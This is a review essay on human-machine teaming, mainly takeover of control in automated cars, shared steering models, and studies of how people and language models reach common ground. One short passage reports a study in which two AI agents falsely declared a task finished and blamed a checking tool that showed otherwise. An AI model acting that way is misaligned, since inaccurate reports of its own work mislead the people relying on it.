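The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks comparing machines to teammates misleads designers. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2021 book, he prefers the terms "tele-bots" for devices that people control and "supertools" for technology that greatly extends what people can do.

His first reason is responsibility. Computers are never liable or accountable, and he expects that to remain true in every legal system. He approves of the US Air Force's switch from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" for its drones, because the new term makes clear that somebody is flying them. Calling a machine a teammate could make it less clear who has to answer for an outcome. That also depends on the law and on what each person was able to do.

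He also argues that imitating people wastes what computers do best. One team of designers had a rescue robot describe its camera's view to the operator in text messages, when the video would have given more detail more quickly. He contrasts this with the Bloomberg Terminal, a financial workstation that displays large amounts of data in windows with fixed positions, so traders know where to look. More than 300,000 people use one, at $20,000 a year each. The da Vinci surgical robot likewise lets surgeons make precise movements in hard-to-reach places, and its manufacturer says plainly that the surgeon performs the operation.

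The objection about trust comes partly from Clifford Nass, who had done much to make the idea of computer teammates respectable. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an experiment with 56 people that tested the claim that people readily form team relationships with computers. Nass's group showed in many studies that people respond socially to computers with human-like designs. Shneiderman replies that this response does not make such designs desirable, since others might work better. Nass later wrote with Victoria Groom that "robots fail as teammates". They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people who expect a robot to fill a human role will react badly when it cannot.

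A driver who thinks of a car as a teammate may expect it to warn of anything unusual, and may take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well. Someone who thinks of it as a tool has less reason to assume this. But dropping the word "teammate" would not remove the danger, because the pilots in the automation studies misjudged their flight management systems even though nothing about those systems resembled a human colleague.

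### Designing for dependence

Supporters of machine teammates can point out that good teamwork is largely behaviour that people can specify and practise. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues draw on the training that airlines developed after accidents in which crews had managed their work badly. In one, an airliner ran out of fuel, and in another, a faulty landing-gear indicator distracted the crew. Early courses dealt with personality and leadership style, and pilots did not much like them. Over two decades, the airlines shifted the training to behaviour that instructors could observe in a simulator.

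One such behaviour is to say what you are about to do, have a colleague check it, and then watch the result together. An autopilot could do the first part without a sense of self, by announcing a change of mode before making it. Shively and colleagues go further and want people and automation to exchange ideas and back each other up as human crews do.

Johnson and Vera reply more generally that systems should be designed around interdependence, meaning who depends on whom and for what. They compare a solo with a duet. The notes may be the same, but players in a duet also have to coordinate, so each needs ways to follow and influence the other. This approach, called coactive design, goes back to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, in which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues made interdependence the central concern in designing robots to work with people.

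Dependence between a person and a machine can be required or opportunistic. Suppose a car can steer itself on a motorway but cannot interpret a police officer who is waving traffic onto the hard shoulder. It then depends on the driver, so it must show early enough that it needs help, and the driver must have a quick way to direct it. The same car can brake for a queue unaided, but a driver who sees brake lights far ahead could help it slow down sooner. This dependence is opportunistic, and a button that widens the gap to the vehicle in front would be enough to support it. Neither design requires the car to have intentions of its own.

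On this approach, the dependencies should shape the automation itself as well as its display. The first Roomba robot vacuums moved more or less at random, so there was no planned route to show. A later model built a map to clean more efficiently, and the map also let its owner see which areas it had cleaned. Other additions let the owner see how long a job would take and schedule the next one. Johnson and Vera conclude that better teamwork often requires a different algorithm.

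Their commercial evidence is weaker. In 2019 they noted that Tesla's driver-assistance cars had been on sale for years, while Google's attempt to remove the driver had not produced a commercial product. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, has since begun selling rides in driverless taxis, so the comparison no longer holds. It was a poor test even in 2019, because a product can reach the market sooner by leaving the hardest part of the job to its user.

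### Where the two camps differ

Shneiderman could accept the map, the button and the early warning and call the result a supertool, while Klein and his co-authors could call it a team player. To that extent the dispute is about words, but the words may affect how people behave. Some evidence counts against "tool". *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed they were dealing with an AI rather than a person. If a misunderstanding could be dangerous, a label that encourages people to correct it has some value.

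The largest disagreement over design is about whether a machine should take the initiative. Issues in Science and Technology's *Human-Centered AI* recounts Shneiderman's public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. She wanted software agents that would take the initiative because they knew the user's interests, and he wanted software that users could understand and control. A car built on her principle might change lanes when it judged that the driver would want it to, while one built on his would show that the lane was clear and wait for a command.

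They also differ on how much the machine should infer about the person. Klein and his co-authors wanted machines to interpret pauses and changes of pace, and Shively and colleagues describe agents that monitor the operator's actions and physiology. Billings and Woods, also on the team-player side, doubted the value of automation that adapts its behaviour to its own assessment of a person's state.

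A third choice is between conversation and display. Someone comparing forty aircraft at once will usually do better with a picture than a spoken description, while a driver watching the road may do better with speech. Designers can settle this choice case by case with experiments. The choice about initiative is harder to settle by experiment because it also determines how much authority the machine has.

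### What language changes

Systems that use language have made part of the 2004 assessment out of date. A traveller can now tell a language model which landmarks they know, ask for the least confusing route, and correct the answer in ordinary words. This makes it much easier to negotiate goals and redirect the machine. But the Basic Compact also requires partners to check and repair their understanding unprompted, and the experiments of 2025 and 2026 are less encouraging about that.

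*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined logs of conversations between people and language models. People were three times as likely as the models to clarify something and sixteen times as likely to make a follow-up request. Part of that gap is expected, since the person usually has the goal and the model is there to help. The figures are therefore better evidence of who works to reach an understanding than of how often the two fail to reach one.

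Poelitz and colleagues designed a harder test, in which a person and the model GPT-4.1 solve a puzzle together. They wanted evidence from coordinated action because a model can repeat its partner's phrases without sharing a plan with them. They reproduced some established findings about pairs of people, but also found clear differences when one partner was an AI. The study covered only one model, which newer ones have since surpassed.

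More recently, *PARLEY* (2026) gave pairs of AI agents cooperative puzzles in which each agent had different information. It attributed 17.4 per cent of failures to communication that did not establish a shared understanding. The agents also failed to keep track of the state of the task. In one case, a checking tool reported that two grids still differed in one place, but both agents declared that the grids matched and blamed the tool. Two agents can therefore agree that a job is finished and both be wrong. The study did not involve people, so it does not show how often a human partner would have caught the mistake.

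A machine that is good at a task may still be a poor teammate. Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, note that OpenAI Five, a group of five programs that had learned to play the video game Dota 2 with one another and beat champion players, did worse when some of the programs had human teammates. Training can reduce this problem. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tested a new training method with 30 people in Overcooked, a game about running a kitchen together. Ten people each played with one machine, and the other 20 played in pairs, each pair with one machine. Nobody was allowed to talk. In layouts that demanded close coordination, teams whose machine had learned by the new method scored higher than teams whose machine had been trained in other ways. The experiment was small and the game is simple, but the result suggests that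 a machine can become a better partner without any conversation.

People and machines may not always need much common ground to work together. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that some participants felt that they and the robot understood each other, some had to keep rephrasing their requests, and some never reached an understanding but found other ways to get the work done. Klein and colleagues had allowed that the amount of common ground needed varies, since a friendly chat requires less precision than a contract. The robot study suggests that some joint tasks can succeed with even less, if the person makes an extra effort. A driver with a few seconds to act would not have time for that.

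Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly at making decisions. This is a demanding comparison, because a combination can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

An AI can also help a team without joining it. *Teaming in the AI Era* (2025) assigned 54 people to teams of three, and each team did three ten-minute tasks over the messaging service Slack. Teams that received AI feedback on their communication scored 62 per cent on average, compared with 60.4 per cent for the others. With only 18 teams, this difference is weak evidence of a benefit.

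Other researchers have made AI a full member of a team without telling the people in it. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) divided 224 students among 30 groups of three people and 67 groups of two people and an AI. The AI was supportive in 33 of the mixed groups and challenged its partners in the other 34. The students expected to work with "two other online students". Concealing the AI separates the effect of its behaviour from the effect of calling it a machine. But it cannot show how much people would trust, correct or rely on a partner they knew was a machine, and drivers and pilots know that they are working with one.

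## Driver and car taking turns

In the debate that de Winter and colleagues published, Joost de Winter argues against Abbink that the car should drive itself wherever it can and the driver should do the rest. His case begins with routine driving, which machines do better. In a 1998 vehicle test, a controller that followed magnets buried in the road kept to the middle of the lane more accurately than a human driver. Adaptive cruise control keeps an almost constant gap to the car in front. People are less steady, and they also get distracted, speed and run red lights. About 1.35 million people die on the world's roads each year, and de Winter finds it surprising that the law still allows manual driving.

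He draws on Thomas Sheridan, who had helped introduce the distinction between sharing and trading control. In a 1995 paper, Sheridan asked whether "human-centred automation" was an oxymoron, since a system may be automatic only to the extent that it does not centre on a human. Keeping a person in the loop also means accepting input that can be slow and unreliable. For this reason, designers of high-speed trains and nuclear power plants had already kept operators' hands off the controls in critical situations.

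The oxymoron argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. A pilot who rules out an airport and has a program plan a new route influences the plan without making the program do any less. But a car can have only one steering angle at a time, so the more the driver determines it, the less the automation does.

De Winter accepts that traded control contributes to crashes. He thinks they should be weighed against the lives that automation saves, and he expects investigators and engineers to remove the causes one by one, as they have in aviation. Bastiaan Petermeijer, the third author, objects that the law makes drivers responsible for their cars, so as long as a car works as designed, people will blame its crashes on human error, regardless of the design. Abbink objects to the comparison with aviation because drivers reach the limits of their automation more often than pilots do, have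 much less time to respond and are mostly amateurs.

Abbink nevertheless agrees that trading control is best once carmakers are ready to take responsibility while the automation drives. He and de Winter disagree about the period before that, when the car still needs someone to take over.

### Four kinds of transition

Lu and de Winter (2015), in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, sort changes of control by who starts them and who is in control afterwards.

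| Who starts it | Who is in control afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | The driver sees roadworks ahead and takes the wheel |
| Driver | Car | The driver switches the automation on |
| Car | Driver | The car issues a takeover request |
| Car | Car | The driver has a heart attack and the car takes over |

Lu and de Winter call a transition active if whoever starts it ends up in control, because that party has usually prepared for it. In a passive transition, control goes to the other party. This is fairly safe when a driver switches the automation on, because the driver has been watching the road until then. It is dangerous when the car passes control to a driver who was doing something else, which is the case most simulator experiments study.

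Whoever starts a transition should know what the other party can do at that moment. This is easy for the driver if a dashboard light shows that the automation is available. It is much harder for the car, which has to work out whether the driver is awake, has seen the hazard and has both hands free. If the car wrongly judges that the driver is ready, it gives the driver authority that they are not able to use.

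The word "active" can mislead, though. Suppose the automation loses track of the lane markings without giving a signal, and the driver notices the car drifting and grabs the wheel. In this scheme the driver started the transition, but had no more time to prepare than if the car had sounded an alarm, and perhaps less. Drivers of Level 2 cars have to be ready for this.

### Seven seconds at 120 kilometres per hour

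Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 kilometres per hour on a dry motorway while its driver watches a video on a tablet. Two crashed cars are blocking the lane. The car detects them 233 metres ahead, issues a takeover request and keeps its speed, so it will reach them in 7 seconds. Researchers call this interval the time budget, and experiments often set it at 7 seconds.

After 1 second the driver has recognised the sound and looked up, and 200 metres remain. After 2 seconds the driver has put the tablet on the passenger seat and taken hold of the wheel, and 167 metres remain. At 2.9 seconds the driver begins to brake or steer, with 137 metres left. The 2.9 seconds is the average from a simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues with the same speed and time budget.

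Braking at 9 metres per second squared stops the car in 62 metres, so the driver could start braking as late as 5.1 seconds after the request and still stop in time. On a wet road that allowed only 5 metres per second squared, the driver would have to start braking within 3.7 seconds.

Braking hard may be the wrong choice if a lorry is close behind. To decide between braking and changing lanes, the driver has to find out what is behind and alongside, and how fast it is moving. The driver also has to work out whether the car is still steering, and regain a feel for the speed and the wheel.

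Experimenters usually stop timing the takeover before all of this has happened. According to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, the takeover generally counts as complete once the driver has turned the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. A driver can do either without having understood the situation.

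Drivers take longer to return to normal driving. Gold's team concluded that drivers need at least 7 seconds' warning. Lu and de Winter compare this with an experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues, in which drivers needed around 40 seconds to resume and stabilise control. The car in the example would travel 1.3 kilometres in that time.

### Average drivers and slow drivers

The largest synthesis of such experiments, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times across 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

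That range partly reflects how much time the drivers had. The longest mean takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Drivers with more time check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over, so a long takeover time can be a good sign. A very short one can mean the driver swerved or braked in alarm.

Drivers holding a device such as a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer to respond on average. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound than to a purely visual request, although few studies made that comparison. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster the next time, and in most of the studies each participant took part in more than one condition. The owner of a reliable Level 3 car, who might see one urgent request in a year, is more like a participant on the first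 attempt.

Crashes depend more on the slow drivers than on the average one. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer mean takeover time also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers having a phone conversation in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. The experiment used the same speed and time budget as the example above. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would not act until 6.1 seconds had passed, and even with full braking would hit the crashed cars at nearly 90 kilometres per hour.

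The published averages leave out some of the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues also point out that nearly all the studies took place in simulators, where a slow response hurts nobody, and that their results cannot show what time budget would be safe. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across four manufacturers. Those times are short, but the drivers were carmakers' test drivers, who are paid to watch the road.

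Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles, and the time budgets recommended in the experiments they tabulated range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers in these experiments took 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended budget left them another 6 seconds. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. More time is not always better, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The car's sensors also limit how early it can warn the driver. If a bend hides crashed cars until they are 150 metres away, a car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour can give at most 4.5 seconds' warning, even if it predicts that its driver will need longer.

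### Gradual and spoken handovers

In most takeover experiments, the automation switches off completely as soon as the driver takes over. *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* (Maggi, Romano and Carsten, 2020) reports a University of Leeds study that tested ways of returning authority in stages. Sixteen drivers each went through 12 handovers in a small simulator. Before each one, the car drove itself for five minutes while the driver searched for arrows on a laptop. Then either the car prompted the driver to take over or the driver started the handover after finishing a set number of searches.

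For the next 2, 7 or 15 seconds, the car's help with steering depended on the design. In one design, the car immediately gave the driver full control of the steering. In two others, it kept steering strongly along the lane, and in a fourth it stepped in only if the driver was about to leave the lane. The driver then had to change lanes, sometimes with another vehicle in the blind spot. In two of the designs, the steering wheel resisted a turn towards that vehicle.

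When the car prompted them to take over, drivers took about 5 seconds on average to put their hands on the wheel and press a button to take control, and the middle 90 per cent took between 2.7 and 8.0 seconds. When they started the handover themselves, they took 9.5 seconds on average, and the slowest 5 per cent took more than 33 seconds. Nobody had a deadline, and some drivers held the wheel for a while before asking for control, apparently because they had chosen to take over before they were ready.

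Drivers also behaved as if whoever had started the handover was in charge. While the car was steering strongly, drivers who had started the handover applied almost 50% more torque than drivers responding to the car's request. In one design, the car steered strongly for a while and then stopped helping. When the car had asked for that handover, half of the drivers later wandered more within the lane. Maggi and colleagues suspect that these drivers thought the car was still steering, which would be a mode error. This did not show up in the questionnaires, because drivers reported having most of the authority with every design.

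Drivers who spent 15 seconds in the intermediate stage crashed half as often during the lane change as those who spent 2 seconds. The experiment was small, and its single screen gave drivers a poor view to the side, so they had to rely more than usual on what they felt through the wheel. Still, it suggests that a gradual handover is worth having when there is time for one. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels 500 metres in 15 seconds, more than twice the distance to the crashed cars in the example.

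Speech can also help prepare the driver. In the thesis *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, Clark (2020) began with how people in high-risk jobs hand over to each other at the end of a shift, often using standard protocols and face-to-face conversation. Clark then tried conversational handovers in a driving simulator, examined how spoken cues and visual displays affect where drivers look, ran design workshops with drivers, and finally tested an assistant called Steeri. Clark recommends that driver and assistant exchange messages as co-drivers throughout the journey, to raise the driver's situation awareness and keep trust at the right level.

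A spoken handover applies the team-player idea quite literally. If the car asks what is in the lane to the left, the answer shows whether the driver has looked, which a hand on the wheel does not. But a question and an answer can easily take 5 seconds, in which a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels 167 metres. Spoken handovers are therefore better suited to a motorway exit known minutes ahead than to an unexpected obstacle.

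### What Cummings and Ryan expected

In a takeover experiment, the driver has usually been using the automation for only minutes and expects something to happen. Cummings and Ryan (2014), in *Shared Authority Concerns in Automated Driving Applications*, worried about ordinary people who would use it for years. They thought that most cars described as driverless were "driver-optional", and argued that anyone who might have to take over at any point must fully understand what the car can do and stay aware of what it is doing. They wanted such cars to remain experimental until independent tests with representative drivers had shown that people could manage this.

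One of their concerns was that automation is brittle: it copes only with what its designers have allowed for. Google's engineers admitted at the time that their car could not handle bad weather or construction areas, and one of its two crashes had happened on roads it had not yet mapped. Testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, with the published version of the paper attached, added drizzle, standing water and police officers' hand signals to the list. Waymo's driverless taxis have since shown that engineers can overcome much of this within a chosen area. Cars that hand control back to a driver avoid the problem by driving themselves only in easy conditions.

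A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved both brittle automation and an inattentive driver. A test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. An attentive driver would probably have had time to brake, since 5.6 seconds is about twice the average takeover time in the experiments.

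Cummings and Ryan had expected boredom to cause this sort of inattention. They cited a 2009 Northwest Airlines flight whose two pilots became absorbed in conversation and their laptops and flew past Minneapolis. Studies of automated driving had already found that people used their phones more and responded more slowly in emergencies. The Tempe driver was a professional whose only job was to watch, so the crash supports Cummings and Ryan's warning quite strongly, although one crash is not enough to establish how often drivers lose attention.

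The Tesla crashes bear more directly on trust. In 2016, a Tesla in Florida drove into the side of a lorry crossing its path. In 2018, another left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier. Both drivers were using Tesla's supervised system, Autopilot, and both died. The NTSB found that they had relied on Autopilot too much and were not paying attention, and criticised Tesla for doing too little to keep them engaged.

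De Winter points out that the investigators found other causes too. The lorry driver had not given way, and at Mountain View the crash cushion in front of the barrier was in poor condition. He is right that automation was not the only cause, but a supervising driver is there to deal with events like a lorry failing to give way, and a working cushion would have made the crash less severe without preventing it. Crashes like these show that too much trust in automation can be fatal, but there are too few of them to tell whether supervised cars are more dangerous than ordinary ones.

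The evidence on their other two warnings is thinner. De Winter and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers had trouble telling which of the car's functions were active, and the wandering drivers at Leeds seem to have made that kind of mistake. The warning about skill loss came mainly from aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration had just advised pilots to fly by hand more often. A driver who uses automation only on motorways still gets practice on every other road, though not in handling a car at motorway speed.

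### Level 3 cars in 2026

Mercedes-Benz avoided most of the takeover problem by limiting its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, to low speeds. When introduced in 2022, the system worked at up to 60 kilometres per hour on certain stretches of motorway and gave drivers 10 seconds' notice to take over. At that speed a car travels 167 metres in 10 seconds and can stop in about 15 metres, so a driver could do nothing for 9 seconds and still avoid a stationary obstacle 167 metres ahead.

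This safety margin meant that owners could rarely use the system. Fortune (2024) reported that in the United States it worked only on specific freeways in California and Nevada, under conditions that included daylight and heavy traffic. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that Mercedes raised the system's speed limit in Germany to 95 kilometres per hour at the end of 2024, while BMW's system, a 6,000-euro option introduced in March 2024, remained limited to 60.

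Neither carmaker kept its system for long. BMW dropped Level 3 from the 7 Series when it updated the car in April 2026, citing limited benefit to customers and weak demand. Mercedes had already removed it from the new S-Class. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) adds that the technology was expensive for something drivers could use in so few situations.

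Kelley Blue Book's *Level 3 Autonomy in a Car Quick Facts* listed only Mercedes, BMW and Honda as having Level 3 production cars on the road in 2025, all with limited availability. The list leaves out China, where two models received conditional approval that year, according to the Chinese newspaper report *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026). Volkswagen has a permit to test a Level 3 car in the Chinese city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce a system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ that lets drivers look away from the road (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

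China has also written the most specific rules. A mandatory national standard, published in August 2026 and effective from July 2027, requires Level 3 and Level 4 systems to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over and show clearly whether the automation is ready, active or off. The manufacturer must explain the system's limits to users. Outside laboratories will run confirmation tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. This partly meets what Cummings and Ryan asked for, although it is not clear whether the tests will include ordinary drivers. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported that the first global technical regulation on automated driving also received formal approval in June 2026.

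In Europe and the United States, Mercedes and BMW have gone back to systems that the driver must supervise. According to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, Mercedes will introduce a hands-free motorway system in the United States in spring 2027 for speeds up to 85 miles per hour (137 kilometres per hour). It can overtake and take exits by itself. This Level 2 system can go much faster than Drive Pilot because it does not have to guarantee the driver 10 seconds' notice, or any notice at all. If it makes a mistake at top speed, a driver who needs 2.7 seconds to respond will travel about 100 metres before responding. The move back to Level 2 therefore makes safety depend more heavily on the driver's attention, even though it looks cautious.

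### Keeping a supervising driver attentive

Regulators have doubted for some time that carmakers do enough to keep drivers paying attention. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, investigated Autopilot over concerns that its controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla changed the software, and a few months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the changes were enough.

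Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The footage shows that people can fall asleep in these cars long enough to be filmed, but not how common this is, since nobody knows how many attentive drivers went unfilmed or how many people fall asleep in cars without automation. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* in October that a Tesla had killed a pedestrian on Interstate 80 in California while reportedly in Full Self-Driving mode, the company's more capable supervised system. That fact alone does not establish whether an attentive driver could have prevented the death.

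EU member states may vote on the same system on 15 December 2026, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group. Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving, which gives drivers a more accurate idea of their job than "Full Self-Driving" did. Popa writes that it already has an approval in Europe, based on a safety file that Tesla asked the authorities to keep sealed. If the file stays sealed, outside researchers cannot check how well the drivers in Tesla's evidence kept watch.

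A car can monitor its driver with sensors in the steering wheel and pedals, which detect whether the driver is touching the controls, and with a camera, which detects where the driver is looking and whether their eyes are open. The car can then issue a warning. Liang and colleagues rate such signals by how well they predict takeover time. The evidence is strongest for signs of physical readiness. Gaze direction strongly predicts a delayed response, but poor light or an obstructed view can stop the camera from detecting it. Measures of what the driver is thinking about, such as heart rate, are still error-prone.

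If it works as intended, monitoring should therefore catch a driver who is asleep or looking at a phone. It is much less able to catch one who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Petermeijer suggests that drivers who have to keep their hands on the wheel may still be mentally distracted. A warning can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but it does not solve the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described.

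Seppelt and Victor (2016), in *Potential Solutions to Human Factors Challenges in Road Vehicle Automation*, pointed out that drivers pay even less attention as automation improves. One solution they proposed was to skip Level 3 and build only two kinds of automation. In delegated driving, the car would never rely on the driver to take over. In shared driving, the driver would understand that they were responsible for the driving and in control of it. Mercedes and BMW have dropped Level 3, at least for now, but a hands-free Level 2 car fits neither kind well, because the driver is responsible for everything the car does but has nothing to do most of the time.

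## Driver and car steering together

Abbink would keep a responsible driver occupied by having driver and car steer at the same time. In the debate that de Winter and colleagues published, he argues that the same software that works out where a car should steer can either turn the wheel by itself or push on it while the driver steers. He therefore blames the six pitfalls on the way designers connect automation to the driver, which they can change without waiting for better software.

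Under shared control, drivers must keep both hands on the wheel, which makes automation less appealing. Abbink replies that drivers supervising the automation under traded control aren't supposed to read or watch films either, so shared control takes away nothing they could safely do. In return, drivers can feel what the automation is doing and where it performs poorly. They have steady work instead of long idle periods, and they keep practising. Because their hands are already on the wheel, they can also use the fast reflexes that keep people upright when they walk or cycle. Abbink accepts that drivers may still take more risks with the extra help, but thinks designers can anticipate this.

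Abbink's group at Delft applied the idea to speed as well as steering. They turned the signals that adaptive cruise control uses into force on the accelerator pedal, which guides the driver's foot as the gap to the car in front changes. Abbink reports that this pedal reduced effort, increased the distance drivers kept and let them respond faster when the automation failed. Drivers using it keep a foot on the accelerator instead of resting both feet on the floor, but they still have to move that foot to the brake if a van cuts in.

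### The horse and the rider

The best-known image for this approach is a horse and rider, from a 2003 NASA report by Frank Flemisch and colleagues. Both influence where they go, and each learns about the other through the forces between them. The rider can direct the horse closely or leave it to follow the path, and can feel through the reins when it hesitates.

*Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, by Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, describes a prototype from Flemisch's group with three modes. In "tight rein", the driver steers with some help. In "loose rein", the car does most of the work, but the driver keeps hold of the controls. In "secured rein", the driver may let go and attend to something else, which the designers would allow only on specially certified roads. This third mode is traded control, so the horse metaphor covers both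 shared and traded control.

Sensors measure how firmly the driver is holding the control. A tighter grip gives the driver more of the steering, and a looser one gives the car more. The grip needed to enter a mode differs from the grip needed to leave it, so small variations don't make the car switch back and forth. If a driver presses the button for tight rein without holding the control, the car warns the driver and delays the change, because otherwise nobody would be steering.

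De Winter objects that horse riding takes considerable skill and has one of the highest injury rates of any recreation. The joke is fair, but riders get hurt for many reasons unrelated to sharing control. He also objects that the metaphor doesn't tell engineers how to build anything. The prototype partly answers this, but a frightened driver may grip hard without meaning to take over.

### Two springs on one wheel

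A simple model shows what happens when two parties hold one steering wheel. Treat the driver's arms as a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the driver intends, θh, with stiffness Kh. Treat the car's steering motor as a second spring that pulls towards the automation's target angle, θa, with stiffness Ka. The wheel settles at the angle θ where the two pulls balance:

Kh(θh − θ) = Ka(θ − θa)

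which gives

θ = (Kh·θh + Ka·θa) / (Kh + Ka)

Each side's share of the stiffness therefore sets its share of the authority. Suppose a driver wants to turn the wheel 10° to give a cyclist more room, while the automation's target is 2°. If the driver's stiffness is 3 and the motor's is 1, the wheel settles at (30 + 2)/4 = 8°, close to what the driver wanted. If the motor's stiffness is 9 instead, the wheel settles at (30 + 18)/12 = 4°, only a quarter of the way from the automation's target to the driver's.

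The driver can also feel the disagreement. The force on the driver's hands is the stiffness of the arms multiplied by the distance from the intended angle, so it is 3 × 2 = 6 units with the weak motor and 3 × 6 = 18 with the strong one. The direction of the force shows which way the automation is steering. This makes the automation observable without the visual distraction that Davidsson found in her displays, because the driver doesn't have to look away from the road.

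The same force makes the car directable. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) explains that drivers can take more authority by gripping harder and tensing opposing muscles, and give it up by relaxing. In the model, this changes the driver's stiffness, Kh. A driver facing the strong motor could get the wheel back to 8° by raising Kh from 3 to 27, but this ninefold increase may be more than the driver can manage in the time available.

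Designers therefore have to compromise when they choose Ka. A stiff motor makes the automation's steering easy to feel but hard to override, and a soft one does the opposite. A motor too strong for any driver to resist would take away the driver's authority, even with the driver's hands still on the wheel.

The model also shows that drivers can feel when the automation is aiming for a different angle, but need another signal to know that it is working when they agree. If the driver and the automation both aim for 5°, the wheel settles at 5° whatever the stiffnesses, and neither pushes against the other. The driver would feel the same thing if the automation had switched itself off. De Winter makes a similar objection, that the forces can be too small to notice, so drivers may not know whether the system is on. Volvo's Pilot Assist, one of his examples, needs status lights and warnings as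 well.

Averaging the two steering inputs can also be worse than following either one. If the driver steers 10° left around an obstacle and the automation steers 10° right with equal stiffness, the wheel stays straight and the car hits the obstacle. Baltzer and colleagues therefore want driver and car to resolve such conflicts at the manoeuvre level, by agreeing on which side to pass before either turns the wheel. There may be no time for this if the obstacle is only a second away.

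In ordinary driving, the more common result is annoyance. A driver who wants to change lanes has to steer against guidance that is holding the car in its lane. Software can try to predict what the driver intends, but de Winter points out that it will sometimes be wrong. Abbink proposes that the automation learn from the driver's corrections. If a driver always gives cyclists more room, the target moves from 2° towards 10° and the conflict fades. But a driver used to the old target then has to learn the new one, an example of the problem Klein and colleagues raised about adaptive machines.

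### Blending without force

In a car with steer-by-wire, no mechanical link connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. A computer can therefore combine the driver's steering with its own before anything reaches the road. Li, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, use a weighted sum:

u = λD·uD + λA·uA

Here uD is the driver's steering angle, uA is the automation's, and the weights λD and λA normally add up to 1. With λD at 0.75, a driver who steers 10° while the automation steers 2° gets 8°, as with the weak motor. But here the driver's hands stay at 10°, so nothing at the wheel shows why the car turns less than the driver asked.

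Blending reduces the driver's work and avoids making them push against a motor, which some drivers find unpleasant. But the driver's authority depends entirely on the weights, so the driver can't gain more by tensing their arms. Li and colleagues try to give the driver back some influence by having the car estimate what the driver intends and switch the weights automatically. They tested this in computer simulations with a model of a driver who had already learned how the controller behaved, so the results don't show how well a real driver would learn it.

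Weights can also change with the driver's state, as in the schemes that Wang, Na and colleagues (2020) describe in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*. Huang, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation*, reduce the automation's authority when its performance declines, so that the driver can compensate. Their system predicts the car's path half a second ahead and compares it with the lane boundaries and the surrounding vehicles. It could detect a fault that was steering the car out of its lane, but not a danger that the car's sensors had missed, which is when a driver most needs the extra authority.

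Plain blending does worse on the two team-player tests than force on the wheel does, because the driver can't feel what the automation is contributing and can redirect it only as far as the software permits.

### Small gains in the lane, higher speeds

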